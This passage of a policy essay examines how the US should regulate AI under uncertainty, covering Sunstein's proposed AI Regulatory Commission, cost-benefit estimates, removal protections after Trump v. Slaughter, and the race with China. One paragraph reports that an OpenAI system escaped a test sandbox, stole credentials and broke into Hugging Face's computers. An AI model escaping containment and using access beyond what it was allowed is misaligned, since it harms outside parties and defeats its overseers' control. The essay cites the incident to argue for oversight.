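At the end of the paper, Sunstein writes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He names AI as one possible case. He says the measures will help people sleep at night, and he accepts that society may take too many precautions ("well, so be it"). This recommendation is hard to reconcile with his warning about losing AI's benefits.

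The two positions are compatible if the warning concerns a ban and the recommendation concerns a milder measure. Testing powerful models before release, for example, might sacrifice little of what AI could offer. But maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, doesn't support such a partial safeguard. If testing makes extinction less likely without ruling it out, extinction is the worst outcome with or without the tests. The case for testing depends on a judgment that it lowers the chance of disaster. Officials can make that judgment without an exact figure, but they need some idea of how much the chance falls to decide how much to spend.

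Sunstein's "So be it" is harder to defend, because elsewhere in the paper he insists that precautions can cause poverty and that regulators should consider best cases, which may include "miracles". An unnecessary rule that delayed a cure for a common disease would lead to deaths. He also gives no test for when waiting becomes imprudent, and he admits that an agency short of information probably cannot calculate the costs and benefits of delay. His conclusions are consistent for safeguards whose costs are modest and fairly well known. For more expensive measures, he says that officials must use judgment and that decision theory cannot determine the right choice.

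### The case for waiting

Other scholars who start from the same uncertainty want regulators to hold back. In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organization, cites Sunstein and the judge Richard Posner on regulating under uncertainty. ICLE argues that detailed rules often do more harm than good when regulators know little about a technology. It recommends "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while agencies collect evidence.

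The argument depends on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial space travel. Congress had the Federal Aviation Administration oversee launches and landings, but barred it from writing safety regulations for human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to disclose the risks to passengers in writing and get their consent, and they remained liable for damage. ICLE credits the law with helping to create an industry that now has reusable rockets, and says the agency can base future standards on real flights.

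The space law is a good model for limited harms that regulators can learn from. A failed tourist flight would mainly kill people who had accepted the danger, and investigators could examine the wreckage. An AI catastrophe could kill people who never accepted the risk, and regulation permitted only after a serious incident might come too late. Option value can also favor early action, because extinction is irreversible, while a bad rule wastes money only until someone repeals it.

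In reply, an advocate of waiting can point out that bad rules are hard to repeal. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that rulemaking has become so burdensome that agencies avoid updating old rules, and that large companies shape new ones to their advantage. He notes that the small social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages. He prefers the general law of contracts, injuries and crimes, which courts can adapt to new technology case by case. As a partial remedy for outdated rules, ICLE suggests giving AI regulations an expiry date and reviewing them regularly. But this also weakens the case for waiting, since a temporary rule limits later choices less.

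Dickinson believes that people greet new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and gives the printing press, comic books and video games as examples. He cites Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) for the warning that frightened lawmakers can lead the law in "unfortunate and even dangerous directions". In that book, Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralyzing. Every course of action, including regulation, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids all of them. It seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, a ban on AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also deny patients any medicines that AI would have helped discover.

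*Laws of Fear* does not support restraint in every case, however. Sunstein also defended a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators may take special precautions even when they cannot estimate the odds reliably, if they consider the costs. The 2024 paper continues that line of thought. In it, he shares the hope that time will turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk. He quotes the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which allows agencies to defer a decision while they gather data but notes that delay also has costs. He disagrees with ICLE and Dickinson about cases where a catastrophe might come before the data. Dickinson's history helps counter exaggerated fears of ordinary harm, but past panics over comic books are weak evidence about a technology that might act on its own.

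### Two attempts to supply numbers

When numbers are missing, economists can try to provide some. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) responds to critics who worry that safety rules could endanger the trillions of dollars the United States has invested in AI. He argues that the country should become more comfortable with losing that investment, because it amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. He would measure AI's possible costs and benefits in "quadrillions or quintillions of dollars".

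Wolfers does not show the calculation. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, and those of the world's 8 billion people to $80 quadrillion. An analyst would have to count future generations or other enormous losses or gains to reach quintillions.

Wolfers assumes that AI could become vastly more powerful, perhaps by improving itself, and that such a system could cause chaos by bringing down a power grid or developing a biological weapon. He gives no probability for this. His comparison shows why investors' losses should carry little weight against human survival, but not how strict the rules should be, because he also expects AI to bring enormous benefits. If a rule sacrificed much of those benefits, the loss could far exceed the trillions already invested.

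The economist Charles Jones adds a probability. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, he multiplies a 1 percent chance of death by $10 million and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, he concludes, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. With annual output of about $86,000 per person, and ignoring growth and discounting, that spending would total about $86,000 per person over 20 years, so it would be worthwhile only if it removed most of the 1 percent risk. Jones compares this spending with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

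Jones argues in a Stanford GSB article (2026) that large action is worthwhile "even if the probability is 1%." Sunstein would ask where the 1 percent comes from. The $10 million value of a statistical life also needs care, since it is a price for small changes in risk, and many people could not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that insurers estimate the damage from imagined disasters. The proposal copies an exercise that the Treasury Department runs each year under a terrorism insurance program created after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Officials write a detailed scenario, and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large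 cloud provider, which takes up to a week to recover.

Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and more than 700 companies may have taken part that year. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, so Carpenter and colleagues think a similar exercise for AI would be cheap even if the estimates were imprecise. They assume that many AI disasters would cause kinds of damage that insurers already understand, such as the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also expect insurers' professional discipline to reduce attention to implausible scenarios.

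Insurers in this exercise estimate the loss if a disaster happens, not how likely it is. Their estimates would still help officials apply Sunstein's method, which requires knowing how bad the worst case is. Writing the scenarios would also reduce ignorance, because officials would have to imagine disasters that nobody had considered. The estimates would probably be most useful for disasters on the scale of a long cloud failure. Insured losses leave out much of what people would suffer in a larger catastrophe, and insurers could not pay claims after human extinction.

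Even for smaller disasters, insurers may hesitate to sell a policy based on an estimate. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build a strong market for AI insurance. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that insurers lack historical data on AI losses, but note that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. Their exercise could begin without a working insurance market, since officials need only the insurers' estimates to compare the cost of a safeguard with the size of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

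## The proposed AI Regulatory Commission and the argument about China

Sunstein thinks the United States needs a new institution to decide which AI safeguards are worth their cost. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, a short post of September 11, 2026, he points out that the country already has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an Environmental Protection Agency and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He writes that it needs an AI Regulatory Commission (AIRC) now because of current risks and growing public worry. Congress could pass other AI laws alongside it.

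### What it should do and what it might do

Sunstein offers sixteen notes on the commission's design, which he calls "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". He is firm about some powers and only raises others as possibilities.

| Function | The commission should | The commission might |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Investigate, and require periodic reports from AI companies | Report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version |
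| Rules | Make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, subject to review by courts | Have a general duty to consider costs and benefits; issue licenses |
| Penalties | Impose civil penalties, subject to review by courts | |
| Emergencies | Issue emergency rules and orders | |
| Other countries | Coordinate with similar bodies abroad and gather information from them | |
| Money and consultation | | Get its funding from AI companies; consult the secretaries of defense and state and the OMB director in some cases |

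The required reports would help with the knowledge problem. A company that has tested a model knows what the model did in the tests, while officials may have only the company's public account.

Licensing would change the industry more than anything else in the table, and Sunstein says the case for it is "not clear". An ordinary rule blocks only the models that break it, but licensing makes a company wait for permission to release any model, so it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose each review costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and one model in fifty would cause a disaster that the review would prevent. Preventing a disaster would then cost $100 billion on average, so licensing would be worthwhile only if a typical disaster did more damage than that.

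The Brookings piece *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* favors licensing every frontier model. Approved outside auditors would examine each model against standards from a neutral technical agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Illinois has already enacted an annual audit requirement for large models. Sunstein does not discuss whether his commission's rules would replace state laws like this one.

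He is equally unsure about making AI companies pay for the commission. With a compulsory levy, the commission would not have to ask Congress for money every year, but its budget would depend on the companies it regulates.

### Costs and benefits in ordinary rules and in emergencies

Sunstein has long defended cost-benefit analysis, so it is surprising that he says only that the commission "might" have to consider costs and benefits. One possible reason is that presidents already require the analysis. A February 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) extended review by OIRA, Sunstein's old office, to independent agencies, so OIRA would review the AIRC's significant rules even if the commission were independent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions an exception only for monetary policy.

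A duty written into the statute would still matter, because a president can revoke an executive order and companies cannot sue an agency for violating Order 12866. Letting companies sue under a statute would discipline the commission, but it could also lead a court to strike down a rule against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein's wording reduces this danger, because he would require only "consideration" of costs and benefits, not proof that the benefits justify the costs.

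Sunstein does not say whether the duty to consider costs would apply in an emergency. Since he attaches it to rulemaking, an order for one company to shut down one model would seem to fall outside it. An emergency rule for the whole industry is a harder case, but the duty would probably still apply unless Congress said otherwise. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip public comment when it has "good cause", and Sunstein notes that the commission could rely on this exception, though he would prefer explicit emergency powers. But the exception would not remove a separate duty to consider costs.

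In an emergency, the commission would not have time for a full impact analysis, but it could do a breakeven calculation. Suppose it wants to suspend a model for a month, at a cost of $300 million, because criminals might use the model to cause a blackout that would do $30 billion of damage. The suspension is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the blackout by at least one percentage point. Officials could set out this reasoning on one page, and a judge could later ask whether they had any reason to believe the suspension would reduce the risk by that much.

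Courts would also have to decide what counts as an emergency. Sunstein would allow emergency action against "imminent or catastrophic threats", so a threat need not be imminent to qualify. Many people who fear human extinction from AI think it could be decades away. Under Sunstein's wording, the commission could use emergency orders against that danger for years and avoid the public comment that ordinary rules require. If Congress required a threat to be both imminent and catastrophic, the commission might be unable to act against a danger whose timing nobody knows. Sunstein thinks courts should "probably" be able to review emergency actions, and the ambiguity about what qualifies is a good reason to guarantee that review.

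### Five members whom the president can fire

Sunstein compares the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress gave several members and independence from the president, with the EPA, which has a single head who answers to the president. He prefers five members and a chair for the AIRC, because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the top of the agency. He also sees a good argument for independence, which would reduce political pressure, though he mentions counterarguments without specifying them.

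An agency is independent in this sense if the president can remove its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Courts at first applied the precedent broadly to other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, but later cases narrowed it.

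The U.S. Supreme Court overruled what remained of the precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He alleged none of the causes listed in the statute and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held by six votes to three that he was entitled to fire them. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and sues them for penalties. Because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, Roberts concluded, the president must be able to fire the people who use it.

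Sunstein wants the AIRC to make rules, investigate companies and impose penalties, so the ruling almost certainly covers it. He calls it unlikely, but not impossible, that Congress could make the commission independent. If Congress tried, the commission would probably survive. Roberts notes that in earlier cases the Court struck down only the protection from removal and left the rest of the statute in force.

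The justices also disagreed about whether independence works. Roberts argued that freeing an agency from the president often makes it more dependent on Congress, and that voters then cannot tell whom to blame. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in dissent that the decision would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to apply nonpartisan expertise, the ABA Journal reports. For AI, the dissent's concern is serious because protection against a rare catastrophe may take longer than one presidency to show results, so one president would face the drawbacks of strict rules while a successor might get the benefit. But an independent commission can make a serious mistake, and voters would have more trouble correcting it.

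The Court left some exceptions open, possibly including one for the Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy. The Court separately ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could keep her job while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Roberts also cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress do its work.

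Congress might be able to use the second exception to divide the job. A body protected from removal could study AI accidents and publish its findings, while an agency under the president made the rules. Sunstein does not propose this, and a body that could fine companies for withholding information might not qualify for the exception. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a somewhat similar body, a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the September 11 attacks, to determine what the government's role should be. Such a commission would raise fewer constitutional problems, but it could not stop a dangerous release.

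As a substitute for independence, Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise, but says it "could be important". It would at least make a firing more embarrassing. However, it would not bind the next president, and a president who dismisses commissioners over policy has little reason to make it. Even a president who kept the promise could press for changes to the commission's rules during OIRA review.

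### Regulating before China does

A common objection to any American AI regulator is that China would not have a similar one. Rep. Liccardo's office argues in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that regulation will not stop AI development and that slower innovation will ensure "China writes the rules for the next century". Sunstein answered this kind of argument in *AI Regulation and the China Question* on September 17, 2026.

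Sunstein starts with smoke from a power plant. Under the common law of nuisance, neighbors can sue the plant for the harm it does them. Their right to sue shouldn't depend on whether China allows similar lawsuits, because the harm and the benefit of reducing it are both domestic. The same goes for the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. If its benefits to Americans exceed its costs to them, the country should keep it whatever China does.

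Climate change is harder because greenhouse gases from every country warm the whole planet. If only the United States cuts emissions, Americans pay the full cost and get a fraction of the climate benefit. Sunstein replies that this fraction still counts. Cutting emissions also removes other pollutants that kill Americans, and he would include the benefits to foreigners. He adds that American action probably encourages other countries to act, though he admits this claim needs more support than he gives.

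AI companies are already subject to laws on libel, trespass, fraud and antitrust, and hardly anyone would suspend those laws until China adopted them. Sunstein imagines an AIRC that would build on them, for instance by protecting property and cybersecurity, much as the FTC builds on older law. Such a commission might be a bad idea for other reasons, but China's inaction would mostly be irrelevant.

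A 2026 accident fits his argument. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, describe how an OpenAI system escaped from a closed test environment while looking for security weaknesses. It reached the internet through a vendor's proxy server, stole credentials and entered the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule requiring companies to isolate such tests properly would have protected Hugging Face even if China had no such rule.

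Sunstein accepts that a badly designed rule could backfire. If a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks also held back AI that defends against them, he says, that "might be very bad". He therefore supports an AIRC provided that it protects against serious domestic risks, does not stifle desirable innovation at home, and does not endanger American interests. He also thinks an agreement with China would be very important.

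Matt Reardon, a reader who commented on Sunstein's post, objected that AI differs from pollution because many people expect the first developer past some threshold of capability to win nearly everything, and because the race to get there carries a small chance of a disaster in which everyone loses. Reardon granted that some AI rules make sense regardless of competition, but said the real debate is about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against extinction.

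Suppose, for example, that American companies as a group have a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe and Chinese companies have the same chance, for a total of about 2 percent. An American rule that halves the American risk lowers the total to about 1.5 percent. Americans are safer even though China has done nothing, as Sunstein would expect. But if the rule also slows American companies so much that Chinese companies see a chance to win and take less care, the Chinese risk might rise to 1.6 percent. The total would then be about 2.1 percent, so the rule would have made Americans less safe.

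Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. When one country restricts emissions, some factories move abroad, but that usually cancels only part of the benefit. In a race, the response abroad could cancel all of it. The harm from delay can also jump suddenly. An American company with a year's lead will still be ahead after two months of required testing, but one with a month's lead could lose the race.

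Sunstein's analogy therefore works for rules against fraud, careless testing and other harms that American companies cause at home. It does not settle whether the United States should adopt a rule strict enough to slow its leading developers. His third condition excludes a rule that would endanger the country by helping a rival, but he gives no way to tell in advance which rules would do so. Reardon's objection has a weakness too, because winning the race is worth less if the winner may lose control of the technology. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so an analyst would have to estimate how much a given rule slows development and how Chinese companies would respond.

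### Existing agencies, light rules and voluntary promises

Another Harvard professor, the economist Jason Furman, shares Sunstein's method but opposes a single AI regulator. Furman sets out six principles in *Regulating AI*. Regulators should weigh AI's risks against the harm from slowing it down, such as cancer deaths from delayed drugs. They should compare AI with fallible humans, so a self-driving car need not be perfect to be worth allowing. The government should remove existing obstacles, including conflicting state laws, which Furman wants federal law to override. Existing agencies should oversee AI in their own fields. New rules should not protect large companies from competition. The government should address some problems, such as lost jobs, with training, wage subsidies and taxes instead of AI regulation.

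Furman argues against what he calls a "super-regulator" because existing agencies have specialized knowledge. The Food and Drug Administration understands medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration understands aircraft, so each can judge the results of AI in its own field. He points out that no agency oversees every product that uses electricity. The James Madison Institute makes a similar comparison in praising a framework in which the White House opposes creating a new federal body to make AI rules. The institute says nobody would put power generation and electric toasters under the same rulebook.

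The electricity comparison also supports Sunstein's case, because the government has special rules for power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the first agency he names, oversees nuclear plants. A company that trains a frontier model is more like a power plant than a toaster, since thousands of products may depend on what it makes. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before the model could be used in a car or medical device that a specialized agency regulates. Existing agencies can handle most uses of AI, but they are poorly placed to oversee what developers do before release.

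Furman is more persuasive about licensing. He warns that a central licensing body could shut out new companies, and that large companies could capture a single regulator. He considers it a "red flag" when technology giants enthusiastically promote regulation. Sunstein's doubts about licensing suggest that he sees some of the same danger. Reporting requirements pose less of this danger, especially if small developers are exempt, because a company can keep working while it files its reports.

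Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, wants even lighter rules. He argues that government should avoid rigid rules that could smother AI "before its benefits are fully understood". More powerful models will always bring additional risks, he says, so an administration that responds to each advance with heavier regulation has no real policy. This is a fair criticism of rules written in a panic, but it is less convincing against an agency that would start by investigating and collecting reports, since these are ways to learn about AI's benefits and dangers.

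The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body to oversee frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. On September 29, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

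Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes this approach. He discusses a voluntary document in which the White House and leading AI companies set out a path toward self-regulation, and calls it a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Voluntary commitments are quick. The six companies are due to have auditors three months after the signing, while Congress would need time to create a commission, which would then have to hire staff and write rules. But because the Accord is not a regulation, no agency has to publish an impact analysis of it, and the public has no formal chance to comment. A company that withdrew would not face the kind of penalty Sunstein wants the AIRC to impose.

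David Hoffman, a professor at Duke, concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that self-regulation is not enough. He blames a failure of governance, not a "rogue AI", and wants outside oversight of frontier testing, Cahoon and Sparacino report. At a Harvard forum, legal scholars discussed the same attack and how the government should respond to it (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

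Only Congress can give a commission the power to make rules and fine companies. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) says that members of the incoming Congress want strict AI regulation, but that any bill must survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance to pass modest rules. Supporters of Sunstein's proposal therefore need either two-thirds of both houses or the signature of a president who could then fire all five commissioners.
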